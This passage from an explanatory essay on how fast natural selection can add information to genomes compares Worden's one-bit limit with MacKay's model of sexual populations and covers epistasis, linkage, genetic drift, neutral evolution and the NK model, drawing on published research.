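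MacKay's 2003 textbook uses yet another measure. It defines the information a population gains as the sum over all sites of log₂(2f), although Worden complains that MacKay never defines it. The sum measures how much more likely the perfect genome has become. After one generation, the chance of drawing a perfect genome has risen by a factor of about 2^11,500, which gives the 11,500 bits. That chance is still only about one in 2^99,988,500, so no population would ever contain such a genome.

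Selected information is an average over the genomes in the population. In a typical genome after the first generation, the 50,004,000 good sites contribute about +5,771.0 bits and the 49,996,000 bad sites contribute about −5,770.5, so the contributions almost cancel. They stop cancelling when good sites clearly outnumber bad ones, and the two measures agree when every site is good.

### How the gain can exceed one bit when half the population dies

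Killing half of a population can add at most one bit of selected information, measured by how much the survivors differ from the population before the cull. Random deaths add none. The full bit requires survival to depend entirely on the genome, so that each surviving type doubles its share. Recombination then breaks up many of the combinations that helped the survivors, and if it mixes the genomes completely, only the 0.46 bits in the frequencies remain.

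Killing half the population supplies at most one bit of selection, relative to the population just before the cull. The extra information comes from repeating the cull, with recombination reshuffling the genes in between. In the 2008 comments, Yudkowsky was willing to accept that a single cull might apply more than one bit because the halves are not chosen at random, but he didn't need to concede this.

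In an asexual population without mutation, every genome is a copy of one in the starting population, so Worden's bound applies in its simplest form. If half the population dies in each generation, the selected information after 1,000 generations is at most 1,000 bits, however large the starting population was.

Recombination lets a population produce genomes that no organism in the first generation had. After 1,000 generations in MacKay's model, an ordinary organism has 3.1 million more good bits than a random one. That is more than 600 standard deviations above the starting average, and the probability of drawing such a genome from the starting population was about one in 2^280,000. No realistic population would have contained one, and an asexual population couldn't have produced it by copying the genomes it already had. The sexual population produced it by repeatedly joining halves of genomes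 that were each a little better than average.

The population moves only a small distance each generation, and the change from the previous generation is never more than one bit. But selected information is measured from where the population would have been without selection. A step of fixed size adds more information the further the population has already moved, for the same reason that extending a square's side from 100 to 101 adds more area than extending it from 1 to 2.

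### One death, many bad variants

Geneticists had found the basis of MacKay's result more than thirty years earlier, while trying to answer Haldane. To explain how selection could maintain variation at thousands of genes without an impossible number of deaths, Sved, Reed and Bodmer, and separately King, proposed in 1967 that organisms survive or die according to their overall quality relative to their competitors. In 1968 Sved and Maynard Smith applied the same idea to the replacement of one variant by another.

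If organisms compete on overall quality, those that die tend to have inherited unusually many bad variants, so each death removes many at once. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution*, a summary of Yudkowsky's post, if organisms have N harmful mutations on average and mate at random, removing the worse half of the population lowers that average by about √N. With an average of 10,000 mutations, the drop is about 100 per genome.

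The same arithmetic accounts for the 25,000 sites that Maynard Smith thought selection could act on at once. Suppose that n sites vary, both versions are equally common at each, and the worse half of the population dies. The better version at each site then has an advantage of about 1.6/√n, or 1% for 25,000 sites. As in Williams's example, this doesn't require a perfect organism, and the survivors only have to replace the dead.

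In Haldane's accounting, a useful variant that starts in half of the population requires selective deaths equal to ln 2, or 0.69, times the population size to replace its alternative. For 10⁸ such replacements, one after another, the total is 69 million times the population size. MacKay's sexual population completes all these replacements in about 25,000 generations, losing half of its newborns in each, so the actual deaths are about 12,600 times the population size. On average, each actual death therefore counts as about 5,500 of the deaths in Haldane's total.

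Yudkowsky accepted part of this in 2008. In the comments on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he still held that each mutation requires a death, as in his 25-megabyte calculation, but agreed that one death could account for several mutations. He said he had not yet reconciled MacKay's result with Worden's and Kimura's.

### Competition for a fixed number of places

MacKay thought that he and Worden disagreed because they defined fitness differently. In MacKay's model, an organism's survival depends on how it ranks among its competitors. In Worden's, as MacKay read it, an organism's genes fix its chance of having offspring whatever the others are like. Geneticists call the first soft selection and the second hard selection. Selection is soft if a wood has nesting sites for 100 pairs of birds and the best 100 pairs get them, because there are still only 100 sites if all the birds improve.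 An example of hard selection is a severe frost that may kill every bird below a certain hardiness, but kills none if all the birds are hardy enough.

Worden calls this distinction a red herring with little effect on his results. Under additive selection on many sites, however, it can have a large effect. Suppose that each pair has four offspring and at least two must survive to keep the population going. The average offspring's chance of survival must then be between 50% and 100%. If genes determine that chance absolutely, improving all 10⁸ sites from a random start can at most double it. The average genome starts with 50 million sites wrong, so dividing the doubling among them gives each an advantage of about 0.0000014%.

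At that strength, the good versions take about 160 million generations to rise from 50% to 90% of the population. The population then holds 53 million bits of selected information, or a third of a bit per generation. In this case the sexual population stays within Worden's limit, even though its genomes are reshuffled every generation and fitness has no complicated interactions. Under soft selection, the good version at each site has an advantage of about 0.012%, nearly 10,000 times as large, because the competitors improve too and selection can always remove the worse half.

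Real populations face both kinds of selection. Territories, mates and food are often limited, which favours MacKay's version, but disease and bad weather can kill an animal whether or not its neighbours are better adapted. The environment may also keep getting worse for a species, for example as its predators and parasites evolve. Even hard selection can then continue long after the species would otherwise have run out of room to improve.

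In nature, luck also affects which animals survive, so selection doesn't remove exactly the worse half. A well-designed fish can be in the wrong place when a predator arrives. Suppose genes account for only 10% of the variation in whatever determines survival, and luck accounts for the rest. In MacKay's model, the first generation then adds about 1,260 good bits instead of 4,000, and 0.046 bits of selected information instead of 0.46. But the information still grows with the square of time. After 1,000 generations it averages about 40 bits per generation, so this much luck slows selection but doesn't restore the one-bit limit.

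### The supply of variation

The random start is a generous assumption because it gives the population both versions of all 10⁸ sites from the beginning, so useful mutations don't have to arise first. In a real species, every member has the same letter at most sites. If half of the sites in MacKay's model had reached fixation in the good state and half in the bad state, the organisms would still average 50% good sites, but they would all be identical and recombination would have no differences to reshuffle.

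The gain therefore depends on the number of sites that vary. If one million of the 10⁸ sites vary, the standard deviation at the start is 500 instead of 5,000, and the first cull adds 400 good bits. By MacKay's equation, the population fixes the good version at all one million sites in about 2,500 generations, gaining a million bits at an average of 400 per generation. Progress then stops until mutation supplies more useful variants. This wait, which Worden considers the main thing slowing evolution, lowers the long-run average. A population can use up its existing variation at hundreds of bits per generation, but over millions of generations it can't use up variation faster than mutation replaces it.

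## Does the faster rate survive when genes interact?

MacKay's sexual population gains thousands of bits per generation because every good bit helps by the same amount, whatever the rest of the genome contains. Worden thinks this assumption is so unrealistic that the result applies to no living species. A protein works only if it folds into the right shape, which depends on its whole chain of amino acids. But in MacKay's model, a protein would work as well as before if any good bit in its gene became bad and any bad one became good.

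Enzymes create the same problem on a larger scale. Cells extract energy from food through the Krebs cycle, a loop of chemical reactions that each need their own enzyme, and the loop stops if any enzyme fails completely. Fitness then behaves more like a product than a sum, because one zero makes the whole product zero. Worden thinks the problem is worse still for complex organs. A brain circuit may need nerve cells of type A to connect to type B but not to types C or D, and one wrong detail can ruin the computation. He adds that bad versions of a gene vastly outnumber good ones, so many generations may pass before a good version appears and selection can spread it.

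### Products and sums

MacKay's result still holds if the only change is that each good bit multiplies an organism's fitness, say by 1.001, instead of adding a fixed amount. The logarithm of fitness is then a sum over the sites. Truncation selection depends only on how organisms rank, and an organism with more good bits ranks higher under either rule. The same half of the population therefore dies, and the survivors improve at exactly the same speed.

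This method fails when a factor is zero, since zero has no logarithm. But the need for an essential part is a problem for MacKay's model only if many organisms lack that part. Nearly every living animal has a working version of every enzyme in the Krebs cycle, and selection mostly acts on small differences in how well those versions work.

Geneticists distinguish functional epistasis from statistical epistasis. Functional epistasis means that the effect of one gene within an organism depends on another gene. Statistical epistasis, as Hansen (2013) explains, comes from a regression of the trait on the genes that organisms carry, and it reflects how much gene interactions help explain the trait's variation within a population. The rest of the genetic variation is mostly additive variance, the part predicted by summing each variant's average effect.

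A device can have the strongest possible functional epistasis and almost no statistical epistasis. Suppose a device works only if all its parts work, each part depends on one site, and the sites vary independently. The additive share of the variation depends on how common the working versions are:

| Organisms with the working version of any one part | Additive share, two-part device | Additive share, forty-part device |
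|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 67% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 95% | 7% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 82% |

In the bottom row, about two thirds of the organisms have a working forty-part device. Most of the others have exactly one broken part, so repairing it helps them, whichever part it is. In the top row, an organism with one of the forty parts almost certainly lacks the others, so the part does nothing for it.

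Worden's examples from chemistry and anatomy show that functional epistasis is pervasive, but not that most of the variation selection acts on is non-additive.

### Parts that are useless alone

His objection is much stronger when a device is new. Suppose the device needs several new variants, each useless without the others, and one organism has them all and leaves 20% more offspring than average. In a stable population, the average organism has two surviving offspring, so this one has 2.4. If its mate has none of the variants, each offspring has a one-half chance of inheriting any given variant.

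A device that needs only one variant passes to an expected 1.2 offspring, so it spreads. A device that needs two passes to an expected 0.6, so it tends to disappear even though it is useful. With forty variants, the expected number is about two trillionths. An asexual organism would pass on the whole combination to every offspring, as would a sexual one if the sites were so close that recombination rarely separated them. Recombination is therefore a handicap for this kind of innovation, and Worden could have put his case more strongly.

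Evolution can avoid the problem if each new variant is useful when it appears. In Worden's own example, a fish evolves an electric organ in ten 4-bit stages, each of which raises fitness. So the disagreement is about how much of evolution consists of small changes that help by themselves.

Worden tries to show that MacKay's answer is absurd by applying it to this organ. He says MacKay's limit allows about 1,000 bits per generation for a genome of a million sites, so the forty-bit organ could easily evolve in one generation. MacKay's model doesn't predict that, because the gain is spread across the whole genome. The first round of selection adds about 400 good bits over the million sites, which raises the frequency of the good version at each site from 50% to 50.04%. The chance of having a particular forty good bits starts at about one in a trillion and rises to only 1.03 times that.

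The population needs roughly 2,500 generations to perfect those forty sites, more than the 1,300 that Worden calculated for his ten stages. In the same time, it also perfects the other 999,960 sites, enough for about 25,000 forty-bit traits. MacKay's population is fast because selection improves all the sites at once, which is possible only if each bit helps on its own.

### The other charges in the dispute

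Worden also finds it absurd that fitness, as a sum of G bits, can take only G + 1 values. This would mean that either the genome determines only about log₂ G bits of the phenotype (27 bits for 10⁸ sites), or huge numbers of different phenotypes happen to be equally fit. The ties arise because MacKay gives every site exactly the same effect. If the effects are slightly unequal, the ties disappear, while the bell curve of fitness and the response to selection hardly change.

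He also argues that MacKay's information is undefinable, because only a privileged observer could know which bits are "fit". This is a fair criticism of MacKay's measure, but selected information doesn't need such an observer, and MacKay's sexual population far exceeds one bit per generation by that measure too.

In the passage that Worden quotes, MacKay claimed only that fitness is "locally a roughly linear function of the genome", meaning that the effects of small changes to the genome roughly add up. MacKay also tried a version in which fitness depends partly on products of pairs of sites, and found the same fast rate. Worden replies that this is still nearly additive. He is right that it is an easy test, because if every product increases fitness, improving a site never does harm, whatever the state of the other sites. A harder test would include changes that are harmful until another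 change has happened.

MacKay argues that Worden assumes hard selection, which can keep a sexual population below one bit per generation even when gene effects simply add up. Settling that dispute would not tell us how genes combine.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post also questioned how Worden's 1995 proof handled sex. One objected that the proof pairs whole genotypes and leaves out both crossing over, in which paired chromosomes exchange segments, and the random assortment of chromosomes. But Worden did discuss crossing over in the passage this reader quoted. He argued that it always lowers the information in the paired genotypes, and called this "a powerful plausibility argument" that crossing over would not break his limit.

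The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Reshuffling also loses information each generation in MacKay's model, yet by the thousandth generation one round of selection and reshuffling adds about 560 bits. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* says Worden's result must be wrong or need additional assumptions. It seems to need additional assumptions. The limit holds with sex if fitness is absolute or if innovations must come one after another.

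### Evidence from selection

Geneticists have long disagreed about how much gene interactions matter, according to *The effect of gene interactions on the long-term response to selection* (Paixão and Barton, 2016). Some consider them unimportant because most variation is additive, while others expect substantial long-term effects.

Research on the monkeyflower supports part of each position. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance* (2015) reports that most genetic variance stays additive when genes interact, and that additive variance is largely enough to predict the response to selection. But the interactions increased additive variance on average for most traits, which should speed up selection, though they reduced it at some combinations of gene frequencies. The paper notes that there is little evidence yet on how general this is.

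Barton (2017), in *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?*, gives a theoretical reason to expect MacKay's result to hold when many genes interact. Much of the genetics of complex traits uses the infinitesimal model, in which so many sites affect a trait that selection barely changes the genetic variance. Textbooks usually justify the model by assuming additive effects, but Barton argues that it also applies when genes interact, provided that selection on each site is weak compared with drift. Epistasis then has ["surprisingly little effect"](#) on the response to selection, even when interactions account for a substantial part of the variance or the fitness landscape has many peaks.

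However, the result holds only if selection on each site stays weak. MacKay's model with 10⁸ sites roughly meets this condition, since the good version at each site has an advantage of only about 0.012%, which is comparable with the effect of drift in a population of 10,000.

*Family-based selection* (2025) reports simulations of selection on a trait's variability, in which interactions between pairs of sites could raise or lower that variability. Interactions slowed the response to selection, and stronger ones slowed it more, but after 100 generations the populations reached a similar level with or without them.

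When interactions mostly point one way, however, selection speeds up if the variants it favours reinforce each other and slows down if they weaken each other, as *Estimating directional epistasis* explains. Lines bred for high and low values of a trait can therefore respond very differently. Forneris, Vitezica and colleagues (2017) studied strong one-sided interactions using real fruit-fly sequences in *Influence of epistasis on response to genomic selection using complete sequence data*, and found that almost all of the response came from a few sites with large effects. MacKay's rate depends on a very large number of sites responding together, so it would greatly overstate the information gained in such a case.

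Breeding experiments show that selection can carry a trait far beyond its original range. Maize breeders at the University of Illinois began selecting for oil content in 1896, and in about a hundred generations they raised it from just under 5% of the kernel to about 20%. This fits the idea that recombination can assemble many small improvements, but it doesn't show how many bits of information the maize gained, and oil is something maize already made.

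Experiments also provide direct evidence against Worden's suggestion that sex can't greatly speed up adaptation. *The Evolution of Sex Is Favoured During Adaptation to New Environments* cites earlier experiments in which sexual groups adapted faster than asexual ones, and reports a new one in which sex became more frequent within populations as they adapted. These organisms had real proteins and metabolic chains, so gene interactions didn't cancel the benefit of recombination. The experiments don't show whether that benefit is a factor of two or of thousands.

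### Neighbours on a chromosome

In MacKay's basic model, a child inherits each site independently of every other. Real sites sit on chromosomes, and neighbouring sites are usually inherited together, which geneticists call linkage. They measure distance along a chromosome in Morgans, where one Morgan is the length that averages one crossover per generation. The human genome is about 35 Morgans long, so a parent passes on its DNA in a few dozen large blocks rather than as millions of separate letters.

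When a useful variant is spreading through a population, a second useful mutation may appear nearby on the chromosome in an organism that lacks the first. The second will disappear as the first takes over, unless a crossover puts both on the same chromosome in time. If the second appears alongside the first instead, it spreads with it, but this gain is smaller on average than the loss in the other case. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, calculated how much this interference slows adaptation.

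Without interference, the number of useful mutations that eventually reach fixation per generation is about 2NUs. Here N is the number of genome copies in the population, U is the rate of useful mutations per genome, and s is their advantage. Divide this by the length of the genome in Morgans and call the result λ₀. The actual rate per Morgan is then approximately

λ = λ₀/(1 + 2λ₀).

Interference hardly lowers the rate when λ₀ is 0.01, but halves it when λ₀ is 0.5. However large λ₀ becomes, the formula never gives more than one fixation per Morgan every two generations. Near that limit, a larger population or stronger selection barely raises the rate, because the population is already producing useful mutations faster than recombination can combine them.

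This isn't a strict ceiling. In Weissman and Barton's simulations, the rate kept rising slowly past the predicted maximum, though they think it is unlikely to go much above one per Morgan per generation in most populations. Other assumptions in their model favor a faster rate. It has no harmful mutations, useful mutations never run out, and their benefits multiply, so none reduces the benefit of another.

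For humans, a limit of half a fixation per Morgan allows about 17 fixations per generation, or 35 bits if each fixed letter is worth two. Fruit flies have much shorter genetic maps, about 1.5 Morgans averaged over the sexes, because males have no crossing over. Their limit is about 1.5 bits per generation. So linkage alone can bring a sexual species close to Worden's figure, even if genes don't interact.

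The limit applies to new mutations, which start as a single copy and are easily lost. It constrains a population much less when both versions of many sites are common from the start, as in MacKay's. Weissman and Barton say that the loss of rare variants hardly matters in the first phase of artificial selection, although linkage between useful variants still slows the response. New mutations start to contribute after some tens of generations, and eventually the rate at which they fix limits further progress. Even a completely uniform population responds to selection after a delay.

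### How fast species have adapted

The formula 2NUs also shows how a shortage of useful mutations can slow evolution. If a population has 20,000 copies of the genome, one newborn copy in 10,000 carries a new useful mutation, and the average advantage is 1%, then selection fixes one new mutation every 25 generations and gains 0.08 bits per generation. Linkage has almost no effect at that rate.

Smith and Eyre-Walker (2002), in *Adaptive protein evolution in Drosophila*, estimated that selection fixed one amino-acid change every 45 years in the lineages of two fruit-fly species. At ten generations a year, that is one every 450 generations, not far from Haldane's estimate of one every 300.

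The estimate for humans is rougher. A typical human protein differs from its chimpanzee counterpart by about two amino acids, one of which changed on the human side. Across 20,000 proteins, that makes about 20,000 changes. Boyko and colleagues (2008) estimated that selection fixed 10–20% of the amino-acid differences between the two species, which would be 2,000 to 4,000 on the human side. If the lineages separated 6.5 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, selection fixed one change every 65 to 130 generations.

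The table counts each fixed letter as two bits, except in MacKay's model, whose two-state sites hold one bit each.

| Rate | Fixations per generation | Bits per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies, estimated (proteins only) | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Human lineage, estimated (proteins only) | 0.008–0.015 | 0.015–0.03 |
| Worden's limit, four offspring per pair | – | 1 |
| Linkage limit, fruit flies | 0.75 | 1.5 |
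| Linkage limit, humans | 17 | 35 |
| MacKay's model, 10⁸ varying sites | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Kimura's measure assigns more bits to a variant that starts rare. If each fly variant started as one copy in a million and each human variant as one in 20,000, the estimates would rise to about 0.04 bits per generation for flies and 0.1 to 0.2 for humans, still below one bit.

The estimates leave out DNA that controls when and where genes are active, where much adaptation probably happens. They also count only fixed changes, so they miss small shifts in frequency at many sites. Barton concludes from a review of the evidence that weakly selected variants may account for a substantial amount of adaptation. On the other hand, some fixed changes only help a species keep up with its parasites or a changing climate, and later changes may undo them.

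Even if the true rates are ten times higher, we can't tell from them which limit is right. They would still be far below MacKay's rate, and would exceed one bit only in the human lineage and only by Kimura's measure. A species can adapt slowly because it has reached a limit or because it has few useful mutations. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, argue that a high proportion of deaths can be selective, which makes a shortage of selective deaths a less likely explanation. Rousselle, Simion and colleagues (2020), in *Is adaptation limited by mutation?*, compared 50 animal species and found some support for a shortage of useful mutations. Among close relatives, the more genetically diverse species fixed useful amino-acid changes faster, though the pattern was more complicated across distant groups.

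MacKay's rate therefore applies best to tuning traits that already vary. If thousands of common variants slightly affect the size of a brain region or the growth rate of its cells, selection can shift them all together, and the gain can reach tens of bits per generation until the variation runs out. Hledík and colleagues also found that a bit spread over many weakly selected sites, as in these traits, takes less selection to maintain than a bit that specifies a single allele.

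New machinery is slower to build. If its components arise as new mutations that each help when they appear, several can spread at once, and mutation and linkage determine the pace. If the components are useless until they are all present, one bit per generation is far too high. Worden's 0.03 bits for the electric organ is closer, though it leaves out the time spent waiting for the right mutations.

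## What does random drift do to the limit?

Hledík and colleagues proved that a finite population, where drift occurs, can in principle gain far more information from a given amount of selection than the older formulas allow. However, drift eliminates most useful new variants, makes very small advantages almost useless, and fills genomes with letters that selection did not favor.

### A bound that grows with the population

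Their bound on the gain in selected information per generation is

ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩,

where N is the number of organisms, C is the cost of selection, and the angle brackets mean an average over many runs of evolution. The factor k is 1 if each offspring has one parent, and 2 if it has two parents and selection acts on the choice of both.

The cost measures how much reproductive success varies. Write x_g for the share of the population with genotype g, and w_g for that genotype's relative fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring divided by the population's average. Then

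C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g.

This is another Kullback-Leibler divergence. Without selection, a randomly chosen parent has genotype g with probability x_g, and with selection the probability is x_g w_g. So C measures, in bits, how much selection shifts the probabilities for one parent's genotype. If every organism has the same expected number of offspring, C is zero. If the less fit half dies and the rest breed equally, the survivors have a relative fitness of 2 and C is one bit.

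When selection is weak, the cost is proportional to the variance in relative fitness, V = Σ x_g(w_g − 1)²:

C ≈ V/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72V.

In *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, Frank (2012) also treats the variance in fitness as information. He shows that it is equivalent to a symmetric version of the divergence, the sum of the values measured in each direction. With weak selection the two values are nearly equal, which is why C contains only half of the variance.

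The proof adds up the effect of selection on each choice of parent. Producing the next generation takes kN choices, and selection shifts each one by C bits, so it can shift the whole generation by at most kNC bits. Summing these shifts over many generations gives the total effect of selection on the population's history. This total includes the effect on the final state and the effect on the route the population took to reach it. Only the effect on the final state counts as selected information at the end, so the gain in selected information can't exceed the total.

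In MacKay's model the cost is one bit, so the limit for 10,000 sexual organisms is 20,000 bits per generation, which agrees with MacKay's own limit of two bits per organism. His population with 10⁸ sites gains at most about 6,000 bits of selected information per generation, well below the limit.

Now take a gentler case. Suppose 10,000 sexual organisms have a fitness variance of 0.01. The standard deviation is then 10%, so an organism one standard deviation above the mean expects 10% more offspring than average. The cost is about 0.0072 bits, and the ceiling is

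2 × 10,000 × 0.0072 ≈ 144 bits per generation,

or about 500 times Kimura's estimate of 0.29. (The approximation matters here. The inequality that holds for selection of any strength, C ≤ V/ln 2, would allow 289 bits.) For a real species, N should be the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. It is often much smaller than the number of living individuals.

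### Why weak selection yields more information per unit of cost

Suppose a site has two variants, each carried by half of a population of 10,000, and each offspring has one parent. Drift alone takes about 14,000 generations on average to fix one of them, and each has an even chance. If one variant has a fitness advantage of 0.004%, its chance of fixation rises to about 60%, a gain of 0.03 bits. The cost of selection, added up over all those generations, is about three millionths of a bit, so the gain is roughly 10,000 times the cost.

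Selection can accumulate this much information at such a low cost because drift would fix one of the variants anyway, so selection only has to bias which one. It applies the same small bias in every generation. For an advantage s, the cost of selection is proportional to s² per generation, or Ns² over about N generations. The final shift in the odds is proportional to Ns, and the information is proportional to the square of that shift, N²s². The information gained per unit of cost is therefore proportional to N.

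At the other extreme, suppose one organism in 10,000 carries a useful variant and no other organism breeds. The variant becomes fixed in one generation. Its carrier has a relative fitness of 10,000, so the cost is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. Drift would have fixed the variant with a probability of one in 10,000, so the selected information is also 13.3 bits, and selection has gained one bit per unit of cost. The bound allows 10,000 times as much. The gain is so far below the bound because fixing the variant in one generation required all 10,000 choices of parent to fall on the same organism. That would almost never happen by chance, but the final population shows only which variant became fixed.

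The table shows what happens between these extremes to a new variant that starts as a single copy in a population of 10,000 with one parent per offspring. The calculations use the standard approximation for the variant's chance of fixation.

| Advantage | Chance of fixation | Selected information (bits) | Bits per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 in 9,100 | 0.0000007 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 4,300 | 0.00009 | 9,500 |
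| 0.1% | 1 in 500 | 0.006 | 4,300 |
| 1% | 1 in 50 | 0.12 | 870 |
| 10% | 1 in 6 | 1.7 | 130 |
| Only carriers breed | certain | 13.3 | 1 |

Hledík and colleagues attribute the much tighter limits of Kimura and Worden to the use of deterministic calculations, in which the favoured variant always wins and selection must drive its entire rise in frequency. They also found that less total selection is needed if it weakens once a variant is common and unlikely to disappear. Breeders face a related trade-off, because very strong selection improves the next generation more but uses up genetic diversity and reduces the long-term response.

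Kimura measured the amount of selection by the load, which compares the average organism with the fittest type. If half of a population has a 1% advantage, the load is about 0.007 when converted to bits, while C is about 0.00002. For a single variant, much of the apparent gain in efficiency therefore comes from using C instead of the load. With many variants, C is more realistic because the variances of independent sites add up without reference to a perfect organism.

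A fitness variance of 0.01 is enough to give 25 million sites the 0.004% advantage from the first example. If both variants start out equally common at every site and recombination keeps the sites independent, the population gains about 700,000 bits by the time most sites are fixed, with no site contributing more than a small fraction of a bit. The average gain is about 50 bits per generation, roughly a third of the ceiling.

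### How far below the ceiling a real species may be

The 144 bits are a ceiling, and the proof doesn't imply that any species comes close to it. In an example from Hledík and colleagues, a population of 10,000 with an average cost of 0.03 bits gains 6 × 10⁸ bits in a million generations, or 10% of the human genome's capacity, but they add that this is "unlikely to have happened". Some selection was probably strong, and therefore inefficient. Conditions also change, and selection in one direction may undo the effects of selection in the other. Part of the cost also comes from removing harmful mutations, which adds no new information.

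The supply of mutations is probably a tighter constraint. When the same researchers simulated a site with recurrent mutation, selected information built up over roughly 1/μ generations, where μ is the mutation rate at the site. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, that is 100 million generations. If all 3 billion sites in the human genome were under weak selection, and each eventually held 0.088 bits, as in their simulated trait, the total would be about 270 million bits, an average gain of less than three bits per generation. This rough calculation doesn't apply to a population that starts with plenty of variation.

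(Physicists have also derived "speed limits" for evolution that bound how fast the average of a trait can change, which is a different quantity from selected information.)

### Advantages too small to matter

The first row of the table has the best ratio of information to cost, but selection has hardly any effect there. An advantage of 0.001% makes the variant's chance of fixation only 10% higher than it would be by luck alone. A variant whose advantage is well below 1/N behaves almost as if it had none.

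De Vladar and Barton explain this by comparing drift to heat in physics. Drift keeps a population from settling into the state of highest fitness, just as heat keeps the particles of a gas from settling into the state of lowest energy. The geneticist Sewall Wright showed that, in the long run, selection multiplies the probability of each state by the population's average fitness in that state, raised to the power 2N. If one state is 0.01% fitter than another, selection multiplies its probability relative to the other by 1.2 when N is 1,000, by 7.4 when N is 10,000, and by about 500 million when N is 100,000.

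Selection can also be ineffective because a sequence is too far from working. Cells control many genes through proteins that attach to short stretches of DNA called binding sites. *Long-term evolution of regulatory DNA sequences. Part 1* (2026) describes how slowly such a site evolves from a random sequence. The sequence starts so far from the best one that changing a letter barely affects fitness, so it changes mostly by random drift.

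Haldane's cost was central to Kimura's case for neutral evolution in his 1968 paper, *Evolutionary rate at the molecular level*. From comparisons of mammalian proteins, he estimated that a chain of 100 amino acids changes by one amino acid every 28 million years. At that rate across the whole genome, a mammal species would replace one base pair about every two years, whereas Haldane had estimated one replacement every 300 generations.

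With four-year generations, the species would complete two replacements per generation. If selection drove every replacement, and each had Haldane's representative cost of selection of 30, the fittest type would need about e⁶⁰, or 10²⁶, times as many offspring as the average. Kimura concluded that the rate was "so high that many of the mutations involved must be neutral ones".

Neutral replacements avoid the problem because they require no deaths from selection. Their rate also doesn't depend on population size. If each genome has u new neutral mutations per generation, a population of N genomes has Nu of them, and each has a 1/N chance of fixation. The population therefore fixes u neutral mutations per generation.

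Kimura's conclusion has lasted better than this argument for it. The figure of 10²⁶ assumes that one death can't count towards many replacements, but in a sexual population such as MacKay's it can. Better evidence for neutrality comes from Kimura and the geneticist Tomoko Ohta, who pointed out that the less important parts of a molecule change faster than the important ones. We should expect this if selection mostly prevents change and most of the changes that remain are due to chance.

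Ohta also showed that whether a mutation is effectively neutral depends on the size of the population. In her nearly neutral theory, developed in the 1970s, many mutations are slightly harmful. In a population of 10,000, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.001% is about 90% as likely to become fixed as a neutral one, but in a population of a million it is less than a ten-millionth as likely. Small populations therefore accumulate many slightly harmful letters as well as neutral ones.

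### Complexity that selection did not build

A letter that spread by chance can become essential later. Suppose a copying error duplicates a gene that does two jobs. If a mutation stops one copy from doing the first job, the other copy still does it, so the organism is unharmed and the mutation can drift to fixation. If the other copy then loses the ability to do the second job, the organism still works, but it now needs both copies. Purifying selection, which removes harmful changes, then preserves them both.

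This is an example of constructive neutral evolution, a theory that the biologist Arlin Stoltzfus set out in 1999. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) explains that the process starts with an excess capacity, such as the spare gene, which makes some otherwise harmful mutations harmless. Drift can then fix them in the population. The result is hard to reverse because many mutations can break a gene and very few can repair it exactly.

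Their more extreme examples come from single-celled organisms. In kinetoplastids, some mitochondrial genes produce working proteins only after the cell heavily edits the RNA copied from them, and the proteins themselves are ordinary. The editing machinery may have begun as enzymes with other functions. Once it could correct errors, errors accumulated in the genes, and the cell could no longer survive without it.

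The same thing can happen when two proteins stick together by accident. If protein B happens to stabilise protein A, then A can accumulate mutations that would otherwise have ruined it, until it can't work without B. *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* cites experiments by Finnigan and colleagues that support a similar history for a protein ring in fungi, which now needs several different kinds of protein. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* emphasises that the organism gains a functional part but ends up no fitter than before.

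Nobody knows how much of the brain arose this way. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* argues that behaviour is especially susceptible because it depends on many interacting components, but acknowledges that the evidence is limited. Selection surely had a large role in the brain, which is useful and takes a lot of energy to run. But selection didn't necessarily build every essential part. *Getting clear about the F-word in genomics* warns that biologists use the phrase "under selection" both for parts that are essential and for parts that selection built.

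### A random genome that selection won't let go

Peck and Waxman (2025) show in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection* how large the gap between the two can be. They use the NK model, which the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed in the 1980s to study gene interactions. A population starts with a single random genome. Useful mutations reach fixation one at a time, harmful ones disappear, and evolution stops at a local optimum, a genome that no single-letter change would improve.

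A genome of 5 million sites is about the size of a bacterium's. If the sites don't interact, the population always reaches the best possible genome. About three quarters of the letters are wrong at the start, so selection has to replace about 3.75 million. Specifying the best of the 4^5,000,000 possible genomes takes 10 million bits.

With maximal epistasis, changing any letter alters the effects of all the others. The fitness of each genome is then effectively an independent random number, and knowing that one genome is good tells us nothing about its neighbours. A genome with L sites has 3L neighbours that differ from it by one letter, or 15 million in this case. Each useful mutation moves the population to a randomly chosen better neighbour, which typically cuts the fraction of genomes that are better still by a factor of about e. After roughly ln(3L) steps, that fraction is below one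 in 15 million, and the population probably has no better neighbour left. The expected number of useful changes is

ln(3L − 1) ≈ 17.

Even a genome of 3 billion sites would stop after about 23.

By then, selection has changed only about one letter in 300,000, and the rest are as random as at the start. Yet a change to any of the 5 million letters would now be harmful, so a biologist who counted the sites under purifying selection would estimate that the genome holds 10 million bits.

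Peck and Waxman instead get about 24 bits, using a version of Watkins's thought experiment about sending a message through evolution. The sender chooses which genomes are fit but can't control which local optimum the population reaches, so the code must assign the same message to all the local optima of a given landscape. About one genome in 15 million is a local optimum. That leaves about 15 million distinct messages, and log₂ 15,000,000 is about 24.

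The biologist Jack Szostak defined functional information as log₂(Ω/Q), where Ω is the number of possible types and Q is the number that perform at least as well as the one in question. A typical local optimum is fitter than all but about one in 15 million genomes, so this measure also gives about 24 bits.

A population can stay stuck at a local optimum even if it reproduces sexually. Peck and Waxman show that, with free recombination, rare genomes that differ from the local optimum at m sites can't take over unless at least one of them is more than 2^(m−1) times as fit as the optimum. For ten sites, the factor is 512. The local optimum can therefore be stable even in an infinite population where every possible genome keeps appearing.

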